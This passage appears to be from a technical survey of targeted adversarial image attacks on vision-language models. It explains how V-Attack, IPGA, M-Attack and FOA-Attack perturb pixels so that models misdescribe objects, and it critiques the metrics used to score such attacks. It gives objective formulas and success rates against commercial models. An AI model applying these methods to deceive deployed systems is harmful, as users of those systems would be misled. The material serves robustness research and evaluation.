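In *V-Attack*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that patch embeddings are poorly suited to changing a single object. In each layer of a vision transformer, an attention block computes a "value" vector for every patch, then gives each patch a weighted average of the values from the whole image. The embedding of the dog's ear therefore contains information about the lawn, a mixing they call semantic entanglement. Their attack uses the value vectors of the last block, before that block mixes them.

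In one example, the highest cosine similarity with the word "dog" was 0.28 among the value vectors and 0.22 among the patch embeddings. The best-matching value vectors also lined up more clearly with the animal. Nie and colleagues call the value vectors "disentangled", but they can only be partly disentangled, because the earlier layers have already mixed the patches.

After a further attention step that makes related values more alike, the program projects each value into the space that CLIP's images and texts share. Write sᵢ(w) for the cosine between the value of patch i and the word w. The program selects the set D of patches whose similarity with "dog" is above the midpoint between the highest and lowest in the image, then changes the image to

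maximise Σ_{i∈D} [sᵢ(cat) − sᵢ(dog)]

If the similarities with "dog" range from 0.04 to 0.28, D contains every patch above 0.16. The rule selects at least one patch even if the picture has no dog. The program repeats the selection in every round, so new patches can enter D as the first ones become less similar to "dog". The objective has no term for patches outside D, and the attack may change pixels anywhere in the picture.

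The main test of V-Attack used 300 photographs. GPT-4o chose the main object in each photograph and a replacement from the same broad category. It then scored the victim model's caption and its answers to three questions about the object, giving half marks for unclear answers. Averaged over four victim models, V-Attack scored 0.57 for captions and 0.56 for questions, compared with 0.45 and 0.41 for M-Attack. V-Attack scored 0.53 and 0.41 against GPT-5, and 0.26 and 0.22 against Claude 4.

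Without patch selection, V-Attack's score for questions on the open model DeepSeek-VL fell from 0.64 to 0.46. V-Attack beat an otherwise identical attack on patch embeddings for every model tested, so value vectors seem better for this purpose, whether or not entanglement is the reason.

None of these scores measures whether the rest of the scene stayed the same. In one example, the attack was supposed to turn bananas into apples. The victim model's caption described a cut apple with a small insect inside and received the full score, because the score depended only on the words for the fruit. When asked which fruit was grouped together on the table, the same model still answered "bananas". Some published captions mention the original surroundings, such as an apple next to an office telephone, but a few chosen examples don't establish how often that happens.

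### Protecting unrelated content in IPGA

*Enhancing Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models through Intermediate Projector Guidance* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds an explicit penalty for changing the rest of the image. Its attack, IPGA, uses BLIP-2's projector, the Q-Former, which has 32 trained query vectors. Each query collects information from the patch embeddings and produces one output. Training optimizes these outputs for matching images with text, but doesn't assign an object to each one.

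IPGA raises the similarity between the target text and the output that matches it best. It also makes the target text more probable as a caption and raises the Q-Former's score for how well the image and text match. All three objectives also push away from the original text.

An extension called residual query alignment ranks the outputs by their similarity to the target text. It lets the few most similar ones change and tries to hold the others, R, in place. With qᵢ for output i and L for the rest of the loss, the attack solves

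minimise L(x + δ) + λ Σ_{i∈R} ‖qᵢ(x + δ) − qᵢ(x)‖²

The second term protects outputs that don't resemble the target, which are not exactly the same as the outputs that describe the table. It also protects an output that describes the apple if that output doesn't resemble "a baseball", and it leaves an output that mixes the baseball with the table free to change.

The test pairs two questions about each photograph. The attacker wants a false answer to one and a correct answer to the other, which concerns something unrelated. The budget was 8/255, and the surrogate used the same image encoder as the open victim model. Each cell gives the success rate on the target question, followed by the accuracy on the unrelated one:

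| Victim model | Chain of Attack | IPGA | IPGA with residual query alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 81.6% / 60.9% | 83.0% / 80.6% | 83.3% / 85.2% |
| InstructBLIP | 76.8% / 70.1% | 83.2% / 80.5% | 85.8% / 86.0% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 64.6% / 65.9% | 66.6% / 70.8% | 66.9% / 74.2% |
| LLaVA | 61.2% / 64.6% | 66.3% / 74.7% | 65.5% / 76.7% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 51.6% / 74.0% | 53.9% / 82.3% | 52.4% / 83.4% |

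Cao and colleagues don't report how often both answers came out as intended for the same image, but the range can be calculated from the two separate rates. On BLIP-2, residual query alignment achieved both for at least 83.3 + 85.2 − 100 = 68.5% of images, and Chain of Attack for at most 60.9%. Residual query alignment therefore did improve on Chain of Attack on this model, although most of the improvement came from IPGA itself. The table doesn't include the accuracy on unaltered photographs, so it isn't clear how many of the remaining errors the attack caused.

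On commercial models, accuracy on unrelated questions was high partly because the attack rarely worked. With residual query alignment, Gemini answered 96% of the unrelated questions correctly but gave the false target answer for only 12% of the images. The figures for OpenAI's GPT were 92% and 22%. These tests used 100 images, so the gains of about five points over plain IPGA could be due to chance.

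One unrelated question is also a weak check on a whole scene. In a published example, the attack changed the colour of a car, and the unrelated question was whether the picture contained any small birds or dogs. LLaVA correctly answered no both times, but it described a crane next to the car before the attack and an ostrich afterwards.

### Crops and clusters

Other attacks work on parts of the image without asking what the parts show. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, introduced M-Attack, the predecessor of M-Attack-V2, with the objective

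maximise (1/M) Σⱼ cos(Eⱼ(C(x + δ)), Eⱼ(C′(x_t)))

where x_t is the target picture and C and C′ are the random crops, enlarged to full size. The embeddings are pooled, but each one now describes only a piece of the picture. A match for the whole image could come from a pattern that works only when the encoder sees all of it. With crops, many overlapping pieces of the altered image have to resemble the target on their own.

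The attack's success depends on cropping the altered image. Without this step, the altered image reached the highest similarity with the target on the surrogate models but had the lowest success rate on the victim models. Leaving the target picture uncropped made little difference. The full attack succeeded on 95% of images against GPT-4o, as judged by a comparison of captions with a pass mark of 0.3. The description contained at least a quarter of the target's keywords for 82% of images, at least half for 54%, and all of them for 13%.

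*Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment* (2025) groups local features into clusters instead. Its attack, FOA-Attack, combines the usual cosine between whole images with a loss based on optimal transport, a method for matching two sets at the lowest total cost. If Cᵢⱼ is the cost of matching cluster i of the altered image with cluster j of the target, the method finds the shares Tᵢⱼ that

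minimise Σᵢⱼ Tᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ

while using up the full weight of every cluster in both images. Suppose the original has a dog and a lawn, and the target has a cat and a sofa, all with equal weight. If the cost is 0.4 for dog and cat, 0.8 for lawn and sofa, and 0.9 for the other two pairs, the cheapest plan matches the dog with the cat and the lawn with the sofa. Unlike the position-by-position alignment of Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar, this can match things in different places. But because every cluster needs a partner, the attack also pulls the lawn towards the sofa.

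FOA-Attack reports higher success rates and closer agreement with the target than earlier attacks. Neither its measures nor M-Attack's test whether anything in the original scene remains. That is reasonable if the attacker wants to replace the whole picture, but not if the attacker wants to change one object and keep the rest, as in the example of the apple and the table.

### Two reasons for poor transfer

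An attack may change the right object on the surrogate and still fail on the victim. *Understanding and Enhancing Encoder-based Adversarial Transferability against Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an earlier version of the *Grounding-Driven Attack* study, tested four untargeted attacks on eight models. The strongest, VT-Attack, changed the meaning of 99.8% of captions from OpenFlamingo and 46.0% from LLaVA, both of which use the same type of image encoder as the surrogate. The rate was 27.6% to 31.6% on four other open models, 11.0% on GPT-4o and 7.6% on Gemini 2.0 Flash.

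One cause, according to the study, is that models attend to different parts of an image. Besides the mismatch between CLIP and LLaVA described in the first section, attention maps of the same photograph differed between two CLIP encoders. VT-Attack often concentrated its changes on background that the surrogate relied on but the victim probably did not. So when an attack targets only a dog, the patches the surrogate associates with "dog" may not be the ones the victim uses to recognize it.

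The other cause is that several patches represent the same object. When the team masked most of a dog, LLaVA still recognized it from what was left. If a dog covers 40 patches and any five are enough to recognize it, an attack that changes 35 still fails to remove the dog. This redundancy hinders removal more than injection, because a few patches may also be enough to make the model report a cat.

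The maps and the masked dog are only illustrations, and attention doesn't always show what a model relies on. The team's own attack provides better evidence. It concentrates on patches related to the caption and disrupts all the patches it associates with each noun phrase. The attack raised the success rate from 31.4% to 39.0% on Qwen2.5-VL and from 31.6% to 41.2% on InternVL3. As with the LLaVA results in the first section, other differences between the attacks may explain part of the gain.

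These causes make it hard to change one object precisely. To fool an unknown model, the attack should cover every patch that might carry information about the dog. If V-Attack's argument about entanglement is right, some of those patches show the lawn. Covering them makes the attack more likely to remove the dog, but also more likely to change the lawn. In principle, an edited picture handles this better, because it provides a reference for how the lawn patches would be if a cat were standing there.

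### Attributes and relations

Changing an attribute is much like changing an object. To make a blue car red, the attack has to change the colour information in the car's patches without changing its shape. Cao and colleagues' examples include a shoe that becomes black and a crate "to the right of the apples" that becomes metal. The crate's position relative to the apples only identifies it, and the attack doesn't try to change that position.

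Suppose instead that a dog stands in front of a child, and the attacker wants the model to report that the dog is behind the child. The model should still report both, and no single patch shows "behind". The evidence is spread over the dog and the child, and includes which one covers the other, how large each appears and where their feet touch the ground. Zhang and colleagues restrict their local attack to noun phrases because the evidence for a verb such as "eating" is also spread over things like the mouth and the food.

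A sentence anchor gives the attack a weak signal. If CLIP treats a sentence as a bag of words, the sentences for "in front of" and "behind" may have almost the same embedding. If their cosine were 0.98, the largest possible difference between an image's similarities with the two would be √(2 − 2 × 0.98) = 0.2. For the dog and cat in the first section, whose cosine was 0.6, it would be 0.89. V-Attack's rule would also select some patches as the best match for "in front of", even though no patch contains the relation.

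An edited picture could specify the change, but it would have to alter three groups of patches. The patches where the dog covered the child must now show the child, those where the dog stood against the lawn must show grass, and others must show part of the dog beside or above the child. Replace-then-Perturb isn't designed for this, since it paints a new object into the hole left by the old one. An image generator might also paint a different dog, in which case the anchor would change the dog as well as its position. Residual query alignment wouldn't prevent that, because it lets the outputs most similar to "the dog is behind the child" change, and those are probably the ones that describe the dog and the child.

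The published tests don't cover such a case. *V-Attack* includes questions that mention relations, such as what a soft cushion is supporting, but they ask about the object. Its instructions for choosing a replacement also exclude position. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) comes closer by checking changed objects in four tasks, including locating them in the image. For the dog and the child, the locations would show whether the dog had apparently moved, but not which of the two was in front.

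## Measuring change of meaning inside the embedding space

An evaluator can measure the result of an attack with the same anchors that guide it, by encoding the altered image and comparing its embedding with the anchors. This takes less computation than querying a victim model and gives a number instead of a sentence to interpret. There are several ways to calculate a score from this comparison, and they can give conflicting results for the same image.

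This example extends the dog and cat example from the first section with a third coordinate for everything else in the picture. The original anchor, "a dog", is (1, 0, 0), the target anchor, "a cat", is (0.6, 0.8, 0), and a photograph of a dog has the embedding (0.5, 0.1, 0.86). The photograph's cosine is 0.50 with the dog anchor and 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.38 with the cat anchor. If an attack moves the embedding to (0.39, 0.33, 0.86), the cosines become 0.39 with the dog anchor and 0.50 with the cat anchor.

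### Gain, loss and margin

Write v₀ for the embedding before the attack, v for the embedding after it, s for the original anchor and r for the target anchor. The simplest measures are

gain = cos(v, r) − cos(v₀, r)
loss = cos(v₀, s) − cos(v, s)
margin = cos(v, r) − cos(v, s)

In the example, the gain is 0.12, the loss is 0.11, and the margin rises from −0.12 to 0.11. The gain roughly measures injection, and the loss roughly measures removal. The rise in the margin always equals the gain plus the loss, so the margin alone doesn't show whether an attack added a cat or only weakened the dog.

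Embedding-space measures are least informative when computed with the surrogate encoder, the one used to create the attack, because the attack optimized them on that encoder. In AttackVLM, for example, optimizing an image toward a target sentence increased similarity on the surrogate more than optimizing it toward a target picture, but worked less well on the victim models.

*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports that, on all 12 victim models, the original and target pictures were slightly more similar in successful attacks than in failed ones. The differences were small and don't establish that similarity causes success, but they are a reason to report the starting similarity along with the gain.

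A gain measured with a sentence isn't comparable with one measured with a picture. *Cross the Gap* (2025) notes that CLIP's training loss compares images only with texts, never images with images or texts with texts. Training therefore never directly adjusted the image-to-image similarity that a picture anchor relies on. Similarity between texts is also loosely constrained. Two captions that both have a cosine of 0.3 with a photograph could have any cosine with each other from −0.82 to 1. (The paper gives a narrower range because it applies the triangle inequality to cosine distance, which doesn't satisfy it.)

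### Nearest-label change

An evaluator who checks only which label is nearest does not have to interpret the size of a cosine. In *ATAC* (2025), a study of defences for CLIP, an attack succeeds if the nearest caption is no longer the correct one. In the example, the nearest label changes from "a dog" to "a cat" when the margin passes zero.

However, the result depends on the list of labels. If we add "a fox" at (0.8, 0.6, 0), the unaltered photograph is still nearest to the dog, but the altered one has a cosine of 0.51 with the fox and 0.50 with the cat. The attack still removes the original label but no longer reaches the target, even though the image and the two anchors have not changed.

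Studies of image search use a more tolerant test based on ranks. For untargeted attacks, *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) measures the share of originally correct matches that drop out of the top k results. For targeted attacks, *Pay Less Attention to Function Words for Free Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2025) requires the target text to rank first or in the top five for the altered image. A target text about a cat could pass the top-five test even if a text about a fox ranked higher. Rates from candidate lists of different lengths aren't comparable, because a longer list makes it easier to push a correct match out of the top five and harder to bring a target in.

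### CLIP similarity against a threshold

Another option is to set a cut-off on the cosine similarity itself. This is common for CLIP similarity between an image and a victim model's description of it, where a low score suggests that the description no longer fits.

Each encoder scores similarity on its own scale, so a threshold that suits one may not suit another. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, LLaVA's captions of unaltered photographs averaged 0.242 with one CLIP encoder and 0.465 with another. A threshold of 0.3 would reject nearly all of them with the first encoder and almost none with the second. Text-only encoders have the same problem. *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (Tacheny, 2026) applied a threshold of 0.8 to 1,379 sentence pairs and accepted 17.5% of them with one encoder and 84.5% with another.

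An attack can also change the similarity very little. Zhang and colleagues' own attack had a 55.4% success rate on LLaVA but lowered the average similarity over five CLIP encoders only from 0.315 to 0.297. Going by AttackVLM's figures for matching and unrelated pictures, the average should have dropped by roughly 0.09 if all the captions that counted as successes had been about something unrelated, so many of them were probably only partly wrong. One weaker attack, with a success rate of 17.6%, left the average slightly higher than before.

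#### Averaging over thresholds from 0.20 to 0.40

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction*, report two success rates for their untargeted attack, DeBias-Attack. The first counts a success when the CLIP similarity is lower than the average for the original images. The second repeats the count at 41 fixed thresholds, from 0.20 to 0.40 in steps of 0.005, and averages the results. They average the results because a comparison at a single threshold can depend on where that threshold happens to fall. If one attack lowers every score to 0.31 and another lowers every score to 0.29, a threshold of 0.30 gives them success rates of 0% and 100%, while a threshold of 0.32 gives both 100%.

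The averaged rate turns out to contain little new information. A description that scores 0.30 counts as a success at every threshold above 0.30, which is half of the range, so it contributes 50%. One that scores 0.25 contributes 75%. As long as all scores lie between 0.20 and 0.40,

averaged success rate ≈ (0.40 − average similarity) / 0.20

The last column below applies this formula to the average similarities that Yu and colleagues report:

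| Victim model | Success against the original average | Average similarity | Success averaged over thresholds | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 10.5% | 0.2973 | 51.3% | 51.4% |
| Qwen2-VL | 30.8% | 0.3017 | 49.1% | 49.2% |
| Claude 3.5 | 67.7% | 0.2981 | 51.0% | 51.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.4% | 0.3264 | 37.1% | 36.8% |
| GPT-4o | 67.5% | 0.3299 | 35.5% | 35.1% |

The averaged rate is therefore the average similarity on a different scale, and 51% doesn't mean that half of the descriptions changed in meaning. A model that had never been attacked would also get 35% if its descriptions had an average similarity of 0.33.

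The two rates rank the victims very differently. BLIP-2 looks the least vulnerable by the first and the most vulnerable by the second. The first rate compares each model with its own normal level, while the second applies the same thresholds to all of them, so a model that always writes low-scoring descriptions looks vulnerable. But about half of the unaltered images should fall below their own average, so the first rate should be near 50% even without an attack. BLIP-2's 10.5% is far below that. Either its scores are very skewed or the threshold wasn't the one the paper describes.

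DeBias-Attack does better than an earlier attack on all five victim models by both rates, so the conclusion that it is stronger doesn't depend on which rate is used. Plotting the success rate at every threshold would preserve more information than averaging. *One Attack to Fool Them All* does this for its scores of written answers, with thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9.

### The semantic plane

Yang and colleagues express the semantic transition as an angle. They aim to certify how far a meaning can change before CLIP's label changes, and they consider ordinary variation in shape, colour or style rather than attacks.

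They start with two prompts that differ only in the intended change, such as "a photo of a gyoza" and "a photo of triangular gyoza". Unless the two embeddings s and r lie on one line, they span a plane, the semantic plane. Two perpendicular directions of length one describe it:

e₁ = s
e₂ = (r − (r · s) s) / ‖r − (r · s) s‖

The first direction is the original anchor, and the second is whatever the target anchor adds to it. The image embedding then splits into a part inside the plane and a part at right angles to it:

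v₀ = v_in + v_out

In the example, e₁ is (1, 0, 0) and e₂ is (0, 1, 0). The inside part of the dog photograph's embedding is (0.5, 0.1, 0), with a length ℓ of 0.51, and the outside part is (0, 0, 0.86). Both anchors lie in the plane, so only the inside part affects the embedding's similarity to them.

The semantic extent φ is the angle between the inside part and the original anchor, measured towards the target. For the photograph, it is the angle whose tangent is 0.1/0.5, or 11.3 degrees. The target anchor itself is at 53.1 degrees. To model the transition, Yang and colleagues turn the inside part and leave its length and the outside part alone:

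v(φ) = ℓ (cos φ e₁ + sin φ e₂) + v_out

The attack in the example did exactly this, turning the embedding to 40 degrees. The whole path looks like this:

| Angle | Cosine with "a dog" | Cosine with "a cat" | Nearest label | Cosine with the old embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11.3° | 0.50 | 0.38 | dog | 1.00 |
| 26.6° | 0.46 | 0.46 | tie | 0.99 |
| 40° | 0.39 | 0.50 | cat | 0.97 |
| 53.1° | 0.31 | 0.51 | cat | 0.93 |

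There is no objective point at which a gyoza is fully triangular, so the path has no natural end. Yang and colleagues suggest two conventional endpoints, the angle of the target prompt or the angle of a reference picture that shows the target.

An evaluator could also measure the angle before and after a real attack, but would need to report ℓ as well, because the angle measures only the balance between the dog and cat meanings. The embedding (0.05, 0.01, 0.999) also has an angle of 11.3 degrees, although it has almost nothing to do with dogs or cats.

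### Classifier cells and certified intervals

A nearest-label classifier divides the sphere into cells, one for each label, and a label can change only where the path crosses a border between two cells. If labels c and c′ have the embeddings u and u′, the difference between their similarities with the image along the path is

m(φ) = A cos φ + B sin φ + C

where A = ℓ e₁ · (u − u′), B = ℓ e₂ · (u − u′) and C = v_out · (u − u′). The program solves m(φ) = 0 for every pair of labels and sorts the solutions. Between neighbouring solutions the label can't change, so each such stretch is a certified interval.

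For the dog and the cat, C is zero and the equation reduces to tan φ = 0.5, so φ is 26.6 degrees. The certificate is "dog" from 11.3 to 26.6 degrees and "cat" from there to 53.1, so the original label applies to 37% of the range. If "a fox" is added to the list, the certificate is "dog" up to 18.4 degrees, "fox" from there to 45, and "cat" after that.

The labels can differ from the prompts that span the plane. When Yang and colleagues made the gyoza in a photograph more triangular, on a scale from 0 to 1, the label stayed "gyoza" up to 0.77 and then became "samosa". Making the photograph softer changed the label to "dumplings" at 0.63, and putting the gyoza on a plate didn't change it.

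#### The assumption behind the angle

The intervals specify exactly which labels CLIP assigns along the path. To interpret the path as a dog turning into a cat, Yang and colleagues must assume that the strength of a meaning in an embedding is the embedding's cosine similarity with the vector for that meaning. If people would judge the strength differently, the certificate would still predict the labels but would no longer describe a change of meaning as people understand it.

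One test of the assumption that similarity puts images in a sensible order used 20 pairs of classes from each of four image collections. For each pair, other images of both classes were sorted along a line from the average embedding of one class to that of the second. The share of images from the second class rose steadily along the line, which supports the assumption. However, the line ran between averages of images rather than text anchors, so the experiment did not test the prompts directly.

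They also allow for a mismatch between images and text. If a matching image and text are never further apart than δ, the label at a given point is safe when

m(φ) > δ ‖u − u′‖ for every rival label

At 40 degrees in the example, cat's margin over dog is 0.11 and the two anchors are 0.89 apart, so the label is guaranteed for δ up to about 0.12. In AttackVLM's measurements, however, a picture and its sentence had a cosine similarity of 0.313, which is a distance of 1.17. No certificate is possible when δ is 1 or more, because m(φ) cannot exceed ‖u − u′‖. Taken literally, the guarantee would therefore not apply to that version of CLIP.

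The problem is less severe in practice because much of the distance comes from the modality gap, which probably affects all caption scores similarly. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the bound becomes conservative when the gap is large. They tried several values of δ but did not estimate its true value, which would have required further annotation.

### Testing the path against real changes

To check whether the path resembles a visible change, Yang and colleagues collected sequences of pictures in which an attribute changes gradually. They fitted an arc through each sequence's embeddings and measured the share of the arc on which the original label survived. The discrepancy is the average difference between this share and the share that the certificate gives. Their baseline, ExactLine, blends the first picture into the last along a straight line and finds the label changes on the way.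 These are some of the discrepancies:

| Change | ExactLine | Path ending at the prompt | Path ending at a reference picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texture of pets (generated pictures) | 18.1% | 7.4% | 6.7% |
| Shape of flowers (generated pictures) | 19.3% | 8.7% | 6.6% |
| Colour of food (generated pictures) | 9.3% | 9.6% | 6.8% |
| Colour of cars (photographs) | 32.8% | 11.3% | 6.2% |
| Viewpoint of aircraft (photographs) | 31.9% | 26.8% | 27.4% |
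| Style of everyday objects (photographs) | 10.5% | 11.9% | 7.8% |

The semantic plane usually follows the sequences better than blending does, although the text-only version does worse than blending in a few cases. The version with a reference picture has an advantage over the text-only version because its end point comes from the last picture of the sequence.

The test has weaknesses that may make the plane look better than it is. CLIP helped order the photographs by their similarity to the prompts, so the reference isn't independent of the geometry it is supposed to check. The discrepancy also measures only how long the original label lasts, so two paths that end at different wrong labels can still have a discrepancy of zero. In about a third of the tests on photographs, the text version had a discrepancy of exactly zero. Yang and colleagues note that this can happen when the sequence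 never changes the label, which shows that the path avoids false alarms but not that it puts the border in the right place.

### What a cosine of 0.97 can hide

At 40 degrees the example has a new nearest label, yet its embedding has a cosine of 0.97 with the old one. The reason is that the outside part makes up 74% of the squared length and doesn't move. For any movement within the plane from φ₀ to φ,

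cos(v₀, v) = 1 − ℓ² (1 − cos(φ − φ₀))

In CLIP, a well-matched image and caption have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3, so ℓ is probably not much larger than that. The embedding's component in the plane could then turn by 90 degrees, and the whole embedding would still have a cosine similarity of about 0.91 with its original position.

Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, give a formula for how close is close enough. Let a be the image's similarity with its nearest label, b its similarity with a rival, and c the cosine between the two labels. The label is certain to beat that rival only while the cosine between the old and new embeddings stays above

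√(1 − (a − b)² / (2(1 − c)))

For the dog and the cat, this is √(1 − 0.12² / 0.8) = 0.991, so a cosine of 0.97 does not guarantee that the meaning is unchanged. The same geometry applied to AttackVLM's figures shows that an embedding could go from a cosine of 0.142 with a sentence, typical of an unrelated photograph, to 0.313, typical of a good illustration, and still have a cosine of 0.98 with its starting point.

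A low cosine doesn't prove that the meaning changed either. If an attack flipped the sign of the third coordinate in the dog photograph's embedding, giving (0.5, 0.1, −0.86), the cosine with the old embedding would drop to −0.48, but the similarities with the dog and the cat would stay at 0.50 and 0.38.

The cosine between the clean and altered images is hard to use as evidence by itself. *VIP* (2025), an attack that hides one object from a vision-language model, uses it as one measure of how well the background survives. A high value is compatible with the background surviving, but also with a different label for the background. *Multimodal Resource-Exhaustion Attacks on Vision-Language Models via Joint Pixel-Prompt Optimization* (2026) describes an attack that makes models write much longer answers. On LLaVA-NeXT, its altered images had a cosine of 0.978 with the originals. The attack may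 not change the answer's meaning, but it shows that a large change in behaviour doesn't require a large movement in CLIP's embedding space.

### Pixel changes that leave the plane

The semantic certificate covers only one path through a space with hundreds of dimensions, but an attacker changes pixels, and nothing keeps the resulting embedding in the plane. A photograph could keep the label "dog" along the whole path to "cat" and still lose it to a pixel change that moves the embedding in another direction. Some points on the path may also not correspond to any image.

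Real attacks seem to leave the plane. Xia and colleagues ran M-Attack on LLaVA-1.5 with full access to its encoder and a perturbation budget of 16/255, and the average cosine similarity between the altered and clean features was 0.385. If ℓ is about 0.3, the lowest possible cosine similarity within the plane is 0.82. The two figures may come from different encoder outputs, but the difference is too large for that to matter much. Yang and colleagues themselves warn against treating their results as guarantees under arbitrary transformations.

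The certificate in *Feature-Space Smoothing* covers every pixel change up to a certain size. The method replaces the encoder's output with the average of its outputs over many noisy copies of the image. This average can change only gradually as the pixels change, which gives a lower limit on the cosine between the clean and altered embeddings. If that limit is above the formula's threshold for every rival label, the nearest label can't change.

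With an added denoising module, the method certified the correct class for 72.6% of ImageNet images against every change with a Euclidean length of up to 0.5, and for 50.0% against every change of up to 1. The classifier distinguished only 50 classes and used a trained vector for each. When CLIP had to find the right caption among the captions of a large photo collection, the method certified at most 9.3% of images at a length of 0.5. Captions of similar scenes lie close together, so their cells are narrow and a small movement can cross a border.

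These lengths are also much smaller than the usual perturbation budgets allow. A perturbation of length 0.5, spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image, changes each colour value by about a third of one step on the 0–255 scale. A budget of 8/255 allows perturbations about 24 times as long.

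## Judging change of meaning from the model's answers

Evaluators can also read what the victim model writes about the altered image instead of using embeddings. This is closer to what an attacker cares about, since users see the answer and never the embedding. Because the answer is free text, most recent studies use another language model to judge whether a phrase such as "a striped pet on a couch" expresses the target meaning.

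### Comparing two descriptions

Many studies follow the procedure that Li and colleagues used for M-Attack. The victim model describes both the altered image and the target picture, and a second language model, the judge, rates the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. Papers call this rating the GPTScore and count the attack on an image as successful if the score reaches a threshold.

Having the victim model describe the target picture makes the test fairer in one respect, because the model's own naming errors don't count against the attack. If the target picture shows a tabby and the model calls every tabby a tiger cub, the attack succeeds when the model also calls the altered image a tiger cub.

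The judge works from a rubric, which Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, and Shahgir and colleagues reuse almost unchanged:

| Score | What the two descriptions have in common |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | Nearly the same meaning |
| 0.8–0.9 | Same subject, closely related descriptions |
| 0.7–0.8 | Same subject and core meaning, some different details |
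| 0.5–0.7 | Same subject, but another perspective or missing details |
| 0.3–0.5 | Same general theme, but different descriptions |
| 0.0–0.2 | Different subjects or unrelated meanings |

Some of the bands share an edge, and the rubric doesn't say what a score between 0.2 and 0.3 means.

The judge must also ignore fine details and give a high score even if one description contains extra information, as long as it doesn't contradict the other. A caption such as "a dog lying next to a tabby on a sofa" can therefore pass, because the dog counts as extra information and the judge never receives a description of the original photograph. So GPTScore tests for injection, and for removal only indirectly. An evaluator could test removal by also using the same prompt to compare the altered image's description with the original's.

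### Pass marks of 0.3 and 0.5

Li and colleagues set the pass mark at 0.3, as does *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*. Yuan and colleagues set it at 0.5, as do Shahgir and colleagues. Under the rubric, two descriptions need the same subject to score 0.5 but only a common theme to score 0.3. A dog on a rug and a tabby on a sofa are both pets indoors, so a judge could reasonably give them 0.3.

The choice has a large effect on the success rate. These are rates for the same answers at three pass marks. FRA-Attack is the attack that Yuan and colleagues propose, and VISTA is the one from *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, here in the version that queries the victim:

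| Attack | Victim model | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | GPT-4o | 86.8% | 61.4% | 39.9% |
| M-Attack | GPT-5.4 | 55.4% | 23.4% | 10.4% |
| FRA-Attack | GPT-5.4 | 75.4% | 44.5% | 26.8% |
| VISTA | GPT-5 | 97% | 69% | 45% |
| VISTA | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 31% | 11% |

FRA-Attack beats M-Attack on GPT-5.4 at every pass mark. But someone who compared FRA-Attack's 44.5% from a paper with a pass mark of 0.5 to M-Attack's 55.4% from a paper with a pass mark of 0.3 would conclude the opposite.

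Even within one study, the pass mark can change which attack comes out ahead. In a test by Li and colleagues on 1,000 images, an earlier attack called AnyAttack scored 21.1% against Claude 3.5 at a pass mark of 0.3, while M-Attack scored 19.4%. At 0.5, AnyAttack scored 4.6% and M-Attack 5.5%. The attacks tested by Yuan and colleagues rank in nearly the same order at all their pass marks. Yuan and colleagues state that the order is always the same, but on Gemini 2.5 Flash, FRA-Attack leads M-Attack-V2 at 0.3 and 0.5 and trails it at 0.7.

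The success rate may even depend on whether a score has to exceed the pass mark or only reach it. Li and colleagues write that a score must exceed 0.3. Their results for 1,000 images are identical at pass marks of 0.4 and 0.5, and at 0.6 and 0.7, for both attacks and all three victim models. The simplest explanation is that the judge mostly gave scores at the lower edges of the rubric's bands, such as 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and that the team counted scores equal to the pass mark as successes. If so, about a quarter of M-Attack's images on GPT-4o scored exactly 0.3, and requiring scores above 0.3 would lower the success rate from 86.8% to 61.4%.

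#### How often a failed attack passes

Some pairs of descriptions will pass even if the attack did nothing, because two random photographs may both show people outdoors. Yuan and colleagues' tests of four older attacks, which mostly fail on current models, give a rough idea of how often this happens. Against the six commercial models, these attacks passed on 0% to 9% of images with a pass mark of 0.3 and on at most 1% with a pass mark of 0.5, so the higher mark removes nearly all of these false successes.

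Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, is an exception. The same four attacks passed on 54% to 68% of images at 0.3 and still passed on 9% to 16% at 0.5. The much stronger M-Attack passed on 72% at 0.3. Perhaps Gemma's descriptions of different pictures have a lot in common. If so, that similarity would account for most of M-Attack's 72% on this model. An evaluator could check by running the judge on descriptions of the unaltered originals and subtracting the resulting pass rate.

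Using the same pass mark wouldn't by itself make studies comparable. M-Attack succeeded on 9% of images against Claude Sonnet 4.6 in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* and on 77% in tests by Yuan and colleagues. Both studies used a pass mark of 0.3 and a perturbation budget of 16/255. With 100 pairs of images in the first study and 1,000 in the second, chance can't explain the 68-point gap. The teams may have run the attack with different surrogates or settings.

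### The same answers with two judges

Shahgir and colleagues tested how much the result depends on the judge. They gave the same 36,000 pairs of captions to Qwen3.8-27B, the open model that was the judge in their main tests, and to OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.937, where 1 means one score predicts the other perfectly. GPT-6.1 Terra's scores were 0.116 higher on average.

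Correlation takes no account of such an offset. If one judge always gave exactly 0.1 more than the other, the correlation would be 1, but the more generous judge would pass many more images. These are the success rates of PRAFAttack on three collections of 1,000 pairs each, averaged over six open victim models, with a pass mark of 0.5. The last two columns show how many points the attack gained when it started from a perturbation made by a trained network instead of a random one:

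| Collection | Qwen judge | GPT judge | Gain, Qwen judge | Gain, GPT judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, first set | 72.6% | 82.4% | 3.7 | 2.9 |
| ImageNet, second set | 69.5% | 80.2% | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| ObjectNet | 53.6% | 68.6% | 5.9 | 4.4 |

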